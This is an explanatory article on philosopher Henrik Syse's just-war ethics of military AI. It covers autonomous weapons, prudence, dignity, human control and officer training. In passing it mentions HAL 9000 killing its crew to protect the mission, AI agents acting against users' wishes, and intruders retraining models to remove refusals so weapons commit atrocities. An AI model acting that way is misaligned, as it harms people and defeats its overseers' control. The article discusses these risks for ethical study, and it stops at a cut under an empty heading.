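# Henrik Syse on just-war ethics and AI on the battlefield

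## Who is Henrik Syse, and what does the just-war tradition ask of a weapon?

Henrik Syse (born 1966) is a Norwegian philosopher who works on the ethics of war. He is a research professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and co-edits the *Journal of Military Ethics*. In recent years he has also written, mostly with colleagues, about whether a machine may decide to kill a person and what soldiers and officers need in order to use artificial intelligence well.

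Armies already use AI to track targets, sift surveillance data and advise commanders. Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023) gave the war in Ukraine as a current example in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*. Syse works from the just-war tradition, a body of thought on when and how states may fight that runs from antiquity and medieval Christian writers to modern international law. He focuses largely on the people who command and operate the weapons, while much of the debate concerns the accuracy or legality of the machines. This focus matters in practice because a targeting system could pass every accuracy test and still leave its operators worse at judging when to hold fire.

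Henrik Syse earned his doctorate at the University of Oslo in 1997, joined PRIO the same year and has been a research professor there since 2015, according to the institute's profile page, *Henrik Syse*. From 2009 to 2013 he taught part-time at the Norwegian Defence University College, which educates the country's officers. He served on the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which awards the Peace Prize, from 2015 to 2020, the last four years as vice chair. He is now also a part-time professor of peace and conflict studies at Oslo New University College.

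Before writing about AI, Syse co-edited two anthologies. He edited *The Ethics of War* (2006), a collection of the central Western texts, with his PRIO colleague Gregory Reichberg and Endre Begby. He then edited *Religion, War, and Ethics* (2014), which covers several religious traditions, with Reichberg and Nicole Hartwell. Syse also co-wrote a 2021 chapter with Reichberg that surveys the ethical debates over battlefield AI and relies on Aristotle and Aquinas for much of its argument.

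### The Journal of Military Ethics

The *Journal of Military Ethics* publishes peer-reviewed work on the resort to force, the conduct of war and the ethical training of soldiers. Syse has been one of its two chief editors since 2009. Martin L. Cook was the other from 2010 to 2017, according to the journal's *About this journal*, and the present co-editor is James L. Cook of the US Air Force Academy. Martin Cook, not James, wrote with Syse on virtue and AI in 2023. He spent most of his career teaching ethics to American officers, later at the Naval War College, according to PRIO's *Martin L. Cook*.

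In their first year as co-editors, Cook and Syse (2010) remarked in *What Should We Mean by 'Military Ethics'?* on how many different things people called military ethics. They had seen football coaches and beauty queens exhort cadets to be good, and had also heard careful philosophical argument.

Under Syse's editorship the journal became one of the places where philosophers argued about drones and robots. Three of its papers reappear in the 2021 chapter:

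- Bradley Strawser's "Moral Predators" (2010) asked whether commanders have a duty to use drones where drones would spare their soldiers needless risk. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, later set the question out for general readers.
- Valerie Morkevicius (2014) asked whether a fighter without emotions could judge rightly in battle.
- Michał Klincewicz (2015) asked whether the complex software that autonomous weapons need would leave them open to hacking.

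The debate in the journal continued. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) summarises a defence of such weapons that was then forthcoming in the journal, and its author thanks Syse for permission to publish the summary. An editor's choice of papers is a poor guide to the editor's own opinions, and here Strawser and Morkevicius take opposing views.

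### The PRIO projects on military AI

PRIO's *Warring with Machines* ran from January 2020 to December 2023 on a grant from the Research Council of Norway. Reichberg led the project, and Syse was one of its members at PRIO. The many outside members included both Cooks, teachers from the American military academies and someone from the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. The group studied people who serve alongside AI-enabled machines at every level of command, in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. It wanted moral guidelines for each of these settings, and worried most that human responsibility would become less clear as machines took over functions from people.

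A smaller project, Digital Competence for Defense, addressed similar concerns in the Norwegian forces. The Norwegian Ministry of Defence funded the project, which ran from November 2021 to October 2022. PRIO lists it among Syse's projects and says one of its questions was how digital technologies would affect decision-making in the national chain of command.

The 2023 volume on AI-enhanced operations grew out of *Warring with Machines*. Syse edited it with George Lucas and Edward Barrett of the US Naval Academy and Kirsi Helkala of the Norwegian Defence University College. Most of its ten papers began as conference talks, including some given in Rome and at the Naval Academy in Annapolis. The editors grouped the papers under four themes: the ethics of AI in warfare, the effect of reliance on AI on human fighters and their control of war, dignity and respect, and gender bias in narratives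 of war. Mark Metcalf writes on how China discusses the ethics of military AI, Patrick Taylor Smith on who is responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does, Kelly Fisher on gender stereotypes about cyber engineers, Sigurd Hovd on the loss of moral skill, and Jovana Davidovic on the purpose of human control. Syse co-wrote the editorial but none of the ten papers, so the arguments in them are not his.

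PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* began in January 2025 and runs to June 2028. Davidovic and Reichberg lead it, and PRIO lists it among Syse's projects. The Research Council of Norway is again funding the work, with a grant that Zaluska (2025), writing for the University of Iowa, put at $1 million. The focus has shifted somewhat from the individual soldier to the entire targeting process. The researchers follow each AI tool in that process from development and testing through purchase to use in the field. They intend to give manufacturers, procurement teams and regulators practical tools for assessing ethical risk.

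### Going to war and fighting it

The just-war tradition treats the decision to go to war separately from how the war is fought. The conditions for going to war, known as *jus ad bellum*, include just cause, legitimate authority, right intention and last resort. If a government invades a neighbour to seize an oil field, the war is unjust because it has no just cause, even if the troops spare every civilian. Syse also applies these conditions to current events. In a commentary published by PRIO in June 2025, he judged the recent attacks on Iran to be preventive war and therefore wrong.

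Many lists of just-war conditions also include a reasonable prospect of success, so that leaders do not sacrifice lives for a hopeless cause. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) applies that condition to the use of AI in decisions to resort to force.

Syse pays special attention to right intention. In a 2023 chapter that he wrote alone, in Norwegian, for the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA), he holds that nobody may wage war to create more enmity or as a pretext for spreading hatred, and that the proper aim is peaceful coexistence. He says the rules of war also serve this aim in practice, because a side that can show it kept them will rebuild trust much sooner after the war.

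*Jus in bello* covers conduct during the war, whoever started it. Its chief rules are distinction, which forbids fighters to target civilians, and proportionality, which requires them to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. If an enemy ammunition truck is parked beside a crowded market, the truck is a lawful target and the traders are not, so a gunner who aims at the stalls violates distinction. Aiming at the truck respects that rule, but the attack would be disproportionate if the blast killed forty people to destroy one load of shells. Waiting until the truck has left town might satisfy both rules.

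Leonard Kahn, in a paper in the 2023 volume, sets stricter conditions for an action in a just war. The action must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and minimize incidental harm to them. The last condition goes beyond proportionality. If a small missile would destroy the truck as surely as a large bomb, dropping the bomb fails Kahn's test even if the extra deaths would be proportionate to the gain.

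Because the two sets of conditions are separate, a conscript in an unjust invasion owes civilians the same care as a soldier defending against it. On the traditional view, the two soldiers also have the same right to shoot at each other. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants, and some reject it.

These rules apply to people's conduct rather than to weapons themselves, so the test for a weapon is whether people can follow the rules while using it. A weapon whose effects nobody can confine to a military target fails that test no matter who uses it. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue that AI-enabled weapons carry distinctive risks of breaking both sets of rules, and that states should reduce those risks while they develop the weapons, under principles of just preparation for war (*jus ante bellum*). A commander who receives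 a badly tested targeting system just before a battle has few good options left.

### Augustine and the control of destructive powers

Syse's Norwegian chapter explains more generally what unites the rules. Much of the ethics of war, he writes, concerns whether people keep control over the destructive powers of human beings and of weapon systems. He takes this idea from Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop whom many regard as a founder of the just-war tradition. Augustine discusses the real evil of war in a famous passage of his polemic against Faustus, a teacher of the rival Manichaean religion. On Syse's reading, the greatest evil is probably the brutality, delight in destruction and *libido dominandi* (the urge to dominate others) that arise in the human heart, rather than the killing itself. Syse concludes that ethics in armed conflict is above all about mental, spiritual and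 physical control.

Syse thinks his view is supported by the history of the word "war", which comes from an old Germanic term for confusion or quarrel. Wars do set off chains of events that nobody imagined at the start. His main historical case is the Second World War, in which the side that defended the rule of law ended up firebombing civilians and dropping atomic bombs. He sees many of the treaties that followed as attempts to make that less likely to happen again.

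Syse treats AI as a new way to lose control. People may give a system wider powers than they understand. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills the crew because its instructions put the mission first and the crew have become a threat to the mission. An enemy may also get into the software. A virus could redirect a swarm of drones, or spread to several swarms before any operator noticed. Syse suspects that people underrate this second danger, since every new dependence on advanced software adds a weakness.

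The step from hearts to weapons is Syse's own. It needs some defence, because Augustine's complaint is about passions, which machines lack, and someone could read the same passage as a recommendation for robots, which do not enjoy cruelty. But whoever sends the robots would still have the urge to dominate, and a machine free of hatred can still do what nobody intended. Control in Syse's broad sense covers both cases, but it is somewhat vague, since self-mastery in a soldier and security in a computer network are very different achievements.

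### Virtue and prudence

Self-mastery belongs to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character traits a person needs to act well. A virtue is a settled disposition, acquired by practice, that lets a soldier keep to a rule, such as the one against firing on civilians, when frightened, exhausted or angry. A medic shows courage by crossing open ground to reach a wounded man, but is merely rash if the aim is to impress the platoon. In *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, Syse and Cook (2023) ask which virtues an AI-driven force needs and how to teach them.

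Prudence is the virtue that matters most for the argument over AI. The word here translates Aristotle's *phronesis*, the trained ability to judge rightly in a particular, uncertain situation, rather than carrying its everyday sense of caution. For example, suppose a car approaches a checkpoint too fast and the driver ignores two warnings, after which the rules of engagement permit the sentry to fire. A prudent sentry notices the mattress on the roof and the children in the back and sees that this is probably a family fleeing, even though no rule said to look for a mattress.

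Aristotle thought that such judgment takes more than intelligence. The person must grasp the principle that one does not harm the innocent, and must also want the right things, because desire directs attention to the facts that matter. An officer who plans a massacre efficiently has skill but no prudence. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, identified a form of prudence specific to war, military prudence (*prudentia militaris*), arguing that a community must be able to repel its enemies as well as govern itself. A battalion commander exercises it when deciding whether to pursue a retreating enemy into a town. The commander must consider the people who live there and what the pursuit would add to the purpose of the war as much as fuel, ambushes and the state of the troops.

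### In, on and out of the loop

How much room a weapon leaves for such judgment depends on the human's role in its operation. Writers on autonomous weapons describe a loop in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and they distinguish three human roles in relation to it.

| Human role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | Software on a drone marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher and proposes a strike; nothing happens until the operator agrees |
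| On the loop | Supervises, with a veto | A ship's air defences fire at incoming missiles unless the watch officer stops them |
| Out of the loop | Only activates the system | A crew launches the Israeli-made Harpy, which searches an area and destroys enemy radars that nobody picked out beforehand |

Once active, a weapon in the last row selects and strikes its targets without a further human decision. If it attacks people, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The rows describe ways of operating, and one machine may be capable of all three. For example, the ship's officer could require approval for every shot in a busy strait and switch to supervision when a salvo is approaching.

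Much military AI does not fire weapons. In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, Reichberg and Syse (2024) distinguish machines that collect data and recommend targets from machines that engage targets without an operator's direct intervention. A system that only recommends is a decision-support system, and it leaves the decision to a person. How much that person really decides can still vary, because an officer counts as "in the loop" whether they have four hours and the raw footage or twenty seconds and a coloured box on a screen.

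## Can it be right to let a machine decide whom to kill in war?

Reichberg and Syse (2021), in *Applying AI on the Battlefield*, survey the ethical arguments for and against lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They leave out legal questions because the law works from different principles. They take a position on only a few points, and they neither call for a ban nor give a plain yes or no on whether a machine may decide whom to kill. The chapter appeared in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (von Braun, Archer et al., 2021), whose lead editor, Joachim von Braun, headed the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences.

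Reichberg and Syse start from the premise that AI, however sophisticated, is a tool, because it has no self-awareness and sets no goals of its own. They call a system autonomous if it selects the means to a goal that somebody else has set. A simple roadside bomb is automatic and a guided missile is automated, whereas the Harpy is autonomous because it selects which radars to attack. They add that people often call a machine autonomous because they do not understand it, and drop the word once they do. If the machine is a tool, responsibility for any wrong it does lies with the people who proposed, designed, operated or directed it.

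Critics object that if a learning system does something nobody could foresee, nobody deserves blame for it, and that killing cannot be just if nobody is responsible for it. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that the people who launch such a weapon know it may behave unpredictably and choose to put others at risk anyway. An officer who releases it over a crowded town acts recklessly even if he could not have known which family it would hit. This reply seems right, and it supports the premise, although it may still be hard to divide the blame between the programmer and the commander.

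Reichberg and Syse predicted alongside the premise in 2021 that machine intelligence would remain highly selective for the foreseeable future. That prediction has aged badly, since general-purpose models now write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Versatility alone does not make them responsible agents, so the premise can stand, but it now has to rest on their lack of aims and awareness rather than on their narrowness.

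### Writing ethics into a weapon

Armies have practical reasons to remove the human operator. A remotely piloted drone needs at least one operator, depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and reacts no faster than its operator. A weapon without an operator must be made to comply with the rules of war in some other way. Reichberg and Syse take their account of the options from a 2008 report for the US Navy by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney.

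Lin and colleagues call it operational morality when designers foresee every situation and program the robot's response to each. Responsibility stays clear because the robot does only what they programmed. This might be enough for a gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea, but nobody can list everything that may happen in a street. A robot there would need functional morality, a built-in capacity to assess a situation and respond to its moral and legal features.

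Programmers can build that capacity from the top down, by turning a moral theory into rules. But rules can conflict. Suppose a robot must never fire on an ambulance and must always protect its convoy, and a gunman starts shooting at the convoy from an ambulance. If both rules are absolute, the robot freezes. If they are only guidelines, it may do something its designers meant to forbid.

Even consistent rules are useless to a robot that cannot tell which one applies. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the features of a situation that matter. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot with orders to prevent harm to human beings, which detects someone holding a knife over a fallen fighter. The person is a surgeon, but the robot may not be able to tell. A programmer could tell it to look for a red cross, but surgeons also work without one. Reichberg and Syse add the real case of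 a Soviet officer who rightly distrusted a computer's warning of an American missile attack.

Current image models would often recognise the surgeon, because they learn from vast numbers of pictures and don't need a list of cues. This makes the example less convincing, but the problem largely remains. A model can still misjudge what matters in a scene unlike anything in its training data, and an enemy has good reason to stage such a scene.

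The bottom-up approach also relies on learning. A machine would acquire good tendencies from examples, roughly as children acquire habits before they can explain them, and designers might add an explicit account of the virtues to check the results. Reichberg and Syse thought this was far off, if feasible at all. A rough civilian version now exists. Developers use examples and feedback to train language models to refuse certain requests, and some also write down the values the model should follow. Training can evidently shape a machine's conduct, but it is much less certain that the conduct would hold up in combat, against people trying to break it.

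### The case for the machines

The main argument for LAWS is that fear and anger impair people's judgment. A machine feels neither, so with sound programming it should keep to the law of war when a soldier who has just lost a friend might not. Reichberg and Syse list further benefits. A commander can send a robot close to its target, a risk soldiers often avoid, and from there it can aim better and endanger fewer bystanders. It could disable an enemy by hitting his foot, whereas a soldier under fire would aim at the torso. A strong robot could also carry many weapons and use the least harmful one that would work.

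Much of this case comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010), he expects robots to behave more ethically than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily damaged property, or hit or kicked non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants.

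These figures show that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but they don't cover robots. Arkin himself listed daunting unsolved problems, including how to tell combatants from non-combatants and how to make clear who is responsible for the machine. His best point is probably that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, which doesn't take much judgment. But the operator of a remotely controlled robot can hold fire too, so this point supports unmanned weapons in general and gives no special reason to remove the operator.

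Reichberg and Syse also credit Bradley Strawser with the claim that using and developing unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons may be a duty, if they would significantly reduce casualties and suffering. Delaying them would be like withholding a tactic known to save lives. This goes further than Strawser did in 2010. As Erich Riesen points out on the Blog of the APA, Strawser argued for a duty to use remotely piloted drones, and he thought the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override that duty.

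Riesen extends Strawser's argument to autonomous weapons, a step Strawser declined to take. He argues that states should spare their soldiers unnecessary psychological and moral risk as well as the risk of death, and that killing exposes soldiers to trauma and guilt even when they do it from a bunker in Nevada. An autonomous weapon would therefore be preferable even if it followed the laws of war only as well as a piloted drone does on average. If it wrongly killed a civilian, designers, testers and regulators would share the guilt, and Riesen thinks many small shares of guilt are less bad than one crushing share. He grants that a diffuse sense of responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but says it cannot affect a machine. He does not address how it could affect the people who decide to launch the machine.

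### Prudence without a will

Reichberg and Syse raise four objections of principle to this case, which would remain even if the technology worked well, and then a group of practical ones. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) says the International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction. Reichberg and Syse's abstract on the PRIO website lists only three objections of principle, concerning emotion, dignity and equal risk, and omits the one that comes first in the chapter.

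Reichberg and Syse argue that a machine cannot be a trustworthy substitute for a human combatant because it cannot have prudence. Some philosophers since Socrates have hoped that enough knowledge would guarantee right action, and Reichberg and Syse see ethical algorithms as the latest form of that hope. On the Aristotelian view, knowledge is always incomplete. A battle is less predictable than the weather, because the enemy can choose what to do next. A rightly ordered will makes up for the missing knowledge, as it did for the sentry who noticed the children in the car. A machine has no will, so it can never have prudence.

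The weak step is the claim that machines will never have a will. Reichberg and Syse concede in a footnote that this is not self-evident, and explain that they are only describing the objection. A defender of LAWS can also deny that the weapon needs prudence, without disputing that claim. Riesen regards hardware and software as extensions of human agency. On this view, people decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how many civilian deaths would be too many, and testing can show whether a machine applies those decisions reliably.

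Biggar (2023), an Oxford theologian who also works from the just-war tradition, explains in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* why deciding beforehand may not be enough. He doubts that anyone can program proportionality as a maximum number of civilian deaths, because the acceptable risk depends on the importance of the target, the other means available and the political consequences, all of which can change while the weapon is in the air. Clearing the area of civilians would not solve everything either, because an army should not kill more enemy soldiers than it needs to, and a machine may not recognise an ambiguous attempt to surrender.

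Riesen's answer therefore works best where little can change between launch and strike. A commander's judgment still governs a weapon that hunts submarines for an hour in an empty stretch of sea. If the same commander sends one into a town for three days, it will mostly encounter situations he never considered. The prudence objection seems to justify limiting where and for how long people may use LAWS, but on its own it does not rule them out everywhere.

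### Mercy and disobedience

Arkin treats emotion as interference. Reichberg and Syse trace this view to the ancient Stoics and contrast it with the work of Valerie Morkevicius and of Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that judgment needs emotion. Mercy can stop a soldier from carrying out a wrongful order or from killing an enemy whose death would achieve nothing. Reichberg and Syse cite Adam Makos's book about a German fighter pilot who spared a crippled American bomber in 1943, though the rules of war allowed him to shoot it down.

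Emotion also does harm, as the survey from Iraq shows, but the objection depends only on the weaker claim that a force without mercy loses a safeguard. Leveringhaus defends a similar view. He thinks human agency matters because a soldier may refuse to kill at the last moment, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected its target will carry out its program. He admits that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, so defenders of LAWS would have to show that the weapons would actually save those lives.

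Reichberg and Syse also take from Johnson and Axinn the claim that it is hard to imagine a machine overriding its software. On this account, a machine without emotion has no basis for departing from its instructions. This is out of date as a description of AI in 2026. Commercial language models refuse instructions every day, and AI agents sometimes do things that neither their users nor their developers wanted. A model that refuses is arguably only following its training, but people also refuse because of how they were raised.

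The chapter's worst case, in which an intruder reprograms a fleet of LAWS to commit atrocities and nothing in the machines prevents it, has held up better. Someone who can alter a model can often train away its refusals, and the change then applies to every copy at once. A corrupt general, by contrast, has to persuade or frighten soldiers one by one, and a few may refuse.

### Death by machine

Many people feel it is degrading for a machine to kill a human being, whatever the outcome. Johnson and Axinn compare a robot to a high-tech mousetrap, which may be acceptable for killing a mouse but denies a person the dignity he deserves. Reichberg and Syse explain the intuition through the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that hostility in war is a relation between persons. A soldier shoots at an enemy because that enemy is himself trying to kill. The enemy could in principle understand and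 even accept this reason, so the attack still treats him as a person. A robot cannot have this kind of relation with him.

One reply is that this picture of war is chivalrous and obsolete. Armies already kill impersonally, with roadside bombs and from high altitude, and few people want to ban those methods for that reason. Leveringhaus gives the example of a gunner who fires a mortar at enemy positions without knowing whom the shell will hit. If that does not violate the dignity of the person killed, Leveringhaus sees no reason why it should be violated when a machine selects one combatant over another.

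Johnson and Axinn think offensive LAWS that hunt people down are always wrong, but they allow an exception for defensive systems. Such a system may kill anyone who enters a forbidden zone, provided the army has announced the zone well in advance. Anyone who crosses the line is presumably hostile, so the system works like a more advanced electric fence. Reichberg and Syse find the distinction useful but think it undermines the argument it was meant to refine. They argue that a publicly known war is also a warning, since soldiers know they become targets when they step onto the battlefield. The whole battlefield is then a forbidden zone, and if a warning makes killing by machine acceptable, an offensive weapon that attacked only combatants would be acceptable too.

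Johnson and Axinn could answer that a conscript, unlike someone who can stay outside a fence, cannot stay out of the war. That difference is real, but it concerns whether the victim had a choice. If death by machine is an affront to dignity in itself, it is still an affront when a sign on the fence warned the victim.

The premise that AI is a tool also weakens the dignity objection. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that the objection's strongest form requires the robot itself to be the killer. If people kill with the robot, whether the killing shows respect depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of the dead. Anyone who agrees with Reichberg and Syse that AI has no agency is left with this weaker form. It may still have some force, since conventions of respect restrain armies in other ways. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect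 for human dignity*, proposes that using LAWS respects dignity if and only if the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what goes on inside the machine.

### Killing without risk

The remaining objection in principle rests on the moral equality of combatants. It holds that soldiers on both sides may kill because each is defending himself against the other. The legal scholar Paul Kahn concluded that this permission depends on shared danger. If one army sends only robots, its soldiers face no threat and lose their right to kill the enemy. Their victory would be without honour, and the professional ethos that keeps war within rules would decay.

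Reichberg and Syse consider three replies. One is Arkin's hope that robots will eventually fight only robots, which would make the risks equal again. They reject this as unlikely to produce a bloodless war. Unless both governments had agreed beforehand that the loser of the robot battle would give in, the losing side would carry on with human soldiers against the winner's machines.

A more radical reply is to reject the moral equality of opposing soldiers. If only the side with the just cause has a right to kill, its soldiers have no duty to put themselves in danger, and it may use any weapon that spares civilians. Syse published a chapter on this dispute in 2015, but here he and Reichberg decline to settle it.

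James Cook, Syse's present co-editor, offers a simpler answer that is compatible with moral equality. He warns against romanticising risk and death in war when technology can protect one's own soldiers and make their fire more accurate. Biggar agrees that fairness in this sense has no place in war, since the aim is to overwhelm the enemy at his weakest point. Cook's reply seems the best of the three. Commanders have always tried to fight from behind walls or from beyond the enemy's range, and a rule against this would condemn most competent generals. Kahn's argument is stronger when one side is safe for the whole of a war, because force then looks less like self-defence and more like punishment.

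### Civilians, opaque software and hackers

The practical objections in the chapter depend on the state of the technology. Reichberg and Syse divide the debate between optimists and pessimists without taking a side. The optimists expect greater precision and fewer deaths, but Reichberg and Syse note that their case depends on machines that discriminate reliably. The pessimists mostly doubt that such machines will arrive soon, and they also fear easier wars and an arms race.

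Discrimination is hardest when irregular fighters wear civilian clothes. People can often see whether someone is angry or afraid, and the chapter says that machines largely could not when it was written. Image and speech models have since become much better at describing what people are doing and seem to feel. But recognizing fear would not be enough to identify a fighter, because a frightened man at a checkpoint may be a reluctant bomber or a father with a sick child. A soldier can ask him a question and watch how he answers, and a weapon would need to be able to do the same before it fired.

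Opaque software is another worry. In 2021 Reichberg and Syse described programs of millions of lines that no single programmer fully understands, and warned that machine learning would make them even less predictable. Much of a learned model's behaviour comes from numerical settings that no programmer wrote, so this concern has grown even as performance has improved. Leveringhaus thinks unpredictability is the real moral problem with autonomous weapons, including those that target only machines. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for a warship. If nobody can contact it once the war is over, it may keep searching for targets, like a landmine that moves. In their 2024 follow-up, Reichberg and Syse call for rigorous testing from the design stage onwards.

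The chapter also reports a prediction that soldiers would distrust such unreliable systems and avoid them, so the promised benefits would never appear. Armies have been less cautious with military AI as a whole. PRIO's announcement of a panel that Reichberg moderated describes a steep increase in reliance on AI tools for warfighting, which has in turn led to a push for more autonomous weapons. These tools include software that only advises, so the increase does not prove that soldiers trust LAWS, but it does suggest that opacity alone will not prevent the use of such weapons in battle.

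An army's own testing cannot remove the danger from hackers or from other armies. An enemy might steal a well-designed weapon and reprogram it. If a weapon is safe only while its software stays secure, its owner has to count the chance of a break-in among the risks to civilians. Some states may never build in ethical limits, though an optimist can reply that a ban would not stop those states.

Biggar comes closer to a verdict than Reichberg and Syse do. He expects a fully autonomous weapon to act imprudently, but he does not conclude that using one is always wrong, because a graver threat justifies a higher risk. He says leaders who consider using one must first face the worst that could happen and be satisfied that it is worth risking. They must also resist the wishful thinking about new technology that he sees in Arkin. If the risk is too great and the only alternative is defeat, he says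 they should accept defeat.

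## What does human control of military AI require of soldiers and commanders?

Syse argues that control depends on the character and training of the people who use the system. A veto gives a watch officer no control if the officer cannot tell when to use it. Reichberg and Syse made this argument briefly at the end of their 2021 chapter, in reply to Marcus Schulzke's 2016 claim that automation makes rules matter more than virtue. By their account, Schulzke reasoned that a machine can follow rules but cannot have virtues. They replied that automation makes the need for virtue more pressing, because soldiers may defer to the machine and gradually lose their own judgment.

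Schulzke also had a better argument, which Rebera and Wood (2025) set out in *Virtues and Rules in War*. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is rested and safe and usually has time to think, so an army can fairly ask the pilot to apply demanding rules. Rules also make conduct more uniform and easier to check afterwards. Rebera and Wood answer that rules only look clearer. A decent pilot would do what the rules require in easy cases anyway, but someone has to use judgment to interpret them in hard ones. I think that answer works, but it narrows Syse's claim. On their view every moral theory needs practical wisdom, so an army that teaches ethics mainly through rules can train prudence too.

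### De-skilling

Reichberg and Syse call the loss they fear "de-skilling." The term comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which described how industrial managers moved craftsmen's skills into machines and procedures. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the term to morality in 2015. She argued that people acquire courage and judgment by practice, so if machines do the fighting, their human supervisors will lack the experience to correct them.

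In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Hovd, a colleague of Syse's at PRIO, disputes the claim that only war can teach military virtue. If that were true, Hovd argues, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army, and most soldiers would see too little combat to acquire it. Hovd takes up Vallor's own example, Hugh Thompson, the American pilot who landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson had grown up in a family that denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church, so he probably had much of his courage before he went to Vietnam.

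Hovd thinks changes in institutions are more likely to cause de-skilling. A basketball player can become less valuable when the league changes its rules, even if his body and training haven't changed. Similarly, an officer's good habits may stop fitting once a new weapon changes what the army can do. Drones made air strikes cheap, and the Obama administration defended them as no different in kind from earlier strikes on enemy leaders. Hovd objects that this defence ignored scale, including what it was like for civilians to live under armed drones. Someone who judges one strike at a time may never see that harm, so Hovd expects de-skilling among military leaders more than among operators.

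Operators are still at risk, though. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that deference is a habit. An officer who accepts the software's answers every day practices deferring to it, even when the answers are good. This argument does not assume that war teaches a special kind of virtue, so Hovd's criticism does not refute it. Only experiments could show how quickly the habit forms and whether training can undo it.

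### Courage and moderation

Syse and Cook ask which virtues could prevent such a loss. They first consider the worry that AI will make courage obsolete, since machines have nothing to fear. They answer that the people who build and operate the machines still feel fear and shame. Following Plato's dialogue *Laches*, they define courage as knowing what one ought to fear.

Syse and Cook note that the main fear in the literature on military AI is often the loss of meaningful human control, which they explain as less room for moral judgment and guidance. A badly programmed machine may do damage before anyone can stop it, or algorithms may interact in ways nobody understood beforehand. A courageous commander takes on a difficult and important mission aware of that danger, and knows when to leave the system switched off. To help commanders, Syse and Cook suggest describing the worst cases, defining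 points of no return, and keeping an expert within reach who can explain the machine.

Some of this sounds more like good staff work than courage. Robert Sparrow has argued that pilots who face no physical danger do not show martial courage. Rebera and Wood reply that soldiers have always had to overcome the fear of disgrace or of failing their comrades, and they cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, who thought most men had more physical courage than moral courage. That reply supports Syse and Cook, because an operator who stops a strike that the whole headquarters is waiting for risks their career, and many brave people would find that harder than risking their life.

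In Plato's *Charmides*, moderation means self-knowledge and self-control. Syse and Cook apply it to the limits of the machine and of the operator's understanding, and to the limits people can place on the machine's use. They worry that someone who commands great force from a safe room may feel almost all-powerful and stop doubting himself.

### Prudence: the Aegis commanders and Petrov

Prudence, for a user of military AI, is largely the ability to gauge risk. Syse and Cook cite interviews that one of them conducted with several commanders of warships with Aegis, a combat system that can defend a ship against missiles without waiting for a human decision. The commanders were very reluctant to put it in autonomous mode and would consider it only in the most contested environments. Syse and Cook treat this as an example of how uncertain people are about powerful systems outside human control,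 and they want commanders who can judge the risk from experience and knowledge of the system. But if a missile is approaching faster than the crew can react, the prudent choice may be to switch the autonomous mode on early.

Their other case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in the 2021 chapter. On 26 September 1983 he was supposed to pass a warning of an American attack to his superiors, but he judged it false, partly because a real attack would have involved more missiles. The warning system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. Syse and Cook think a Soviet counterattack would probably have followed if he had obeyed, but that is hard to know, since his superiors might have had doubts too.

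They admit that a wrong hunch would have meant disaster for the Soviet Union. One lucky escape cannot show that officers who distrust computers are usually right. But Petrov distrusted the alarm because he knew roughly how a nuclear war would begin, and the alarm did not fit that pattern. An officer whose only knowledge of the enemy came from the same screen would have had nothing to compare the alarm with.

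### Storytelling and training

Syse and Cook add a virtue of their own, storytelling, because detailed knowledge of AI will increasingly belong to specialists and somebody has to explain it to soldiers, politicians and the public. In their example, one of them walked into a restaurant that looked familiar, and his daughter told him to check Google, which showed that he had been there almost exactly a year before. He had once ticked a box letting Google use his location, but nobody had told him in plain terms what agreeing would mean or what the alternatives were.

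Syse and Cook place good storytelling, like an Aristotelian virtue, between two extremes, here purely technical language and science fiction that promises salvation or catastrophe. They suggest that every maker of high-technology weapons should perhaps have to employ a "chief storytelling officer". This seems the weakest of their proposals, because a storyteller employed by the manufacturer has a reason to tell stories that help sell the weapons. An army would learn more from someone independent who could say where the system had failed in tests.

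Not everyone needs the same training, and Syse and Cook do not expect every user of an AI-guided weapon to master the technology. A user may lack even the basic grasp that a bomber pilot has of the aircraft and its bombs. Ordinary soldiers should learn to operate the technology and to recognise the situations in which it is known to fail, much as they learn to notice when a gun is about to misfire or a compass is wrong. Training should not make them too cautious, because hesitation can be deadly when they have only seconds to act.

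### Tested, but not fully explained

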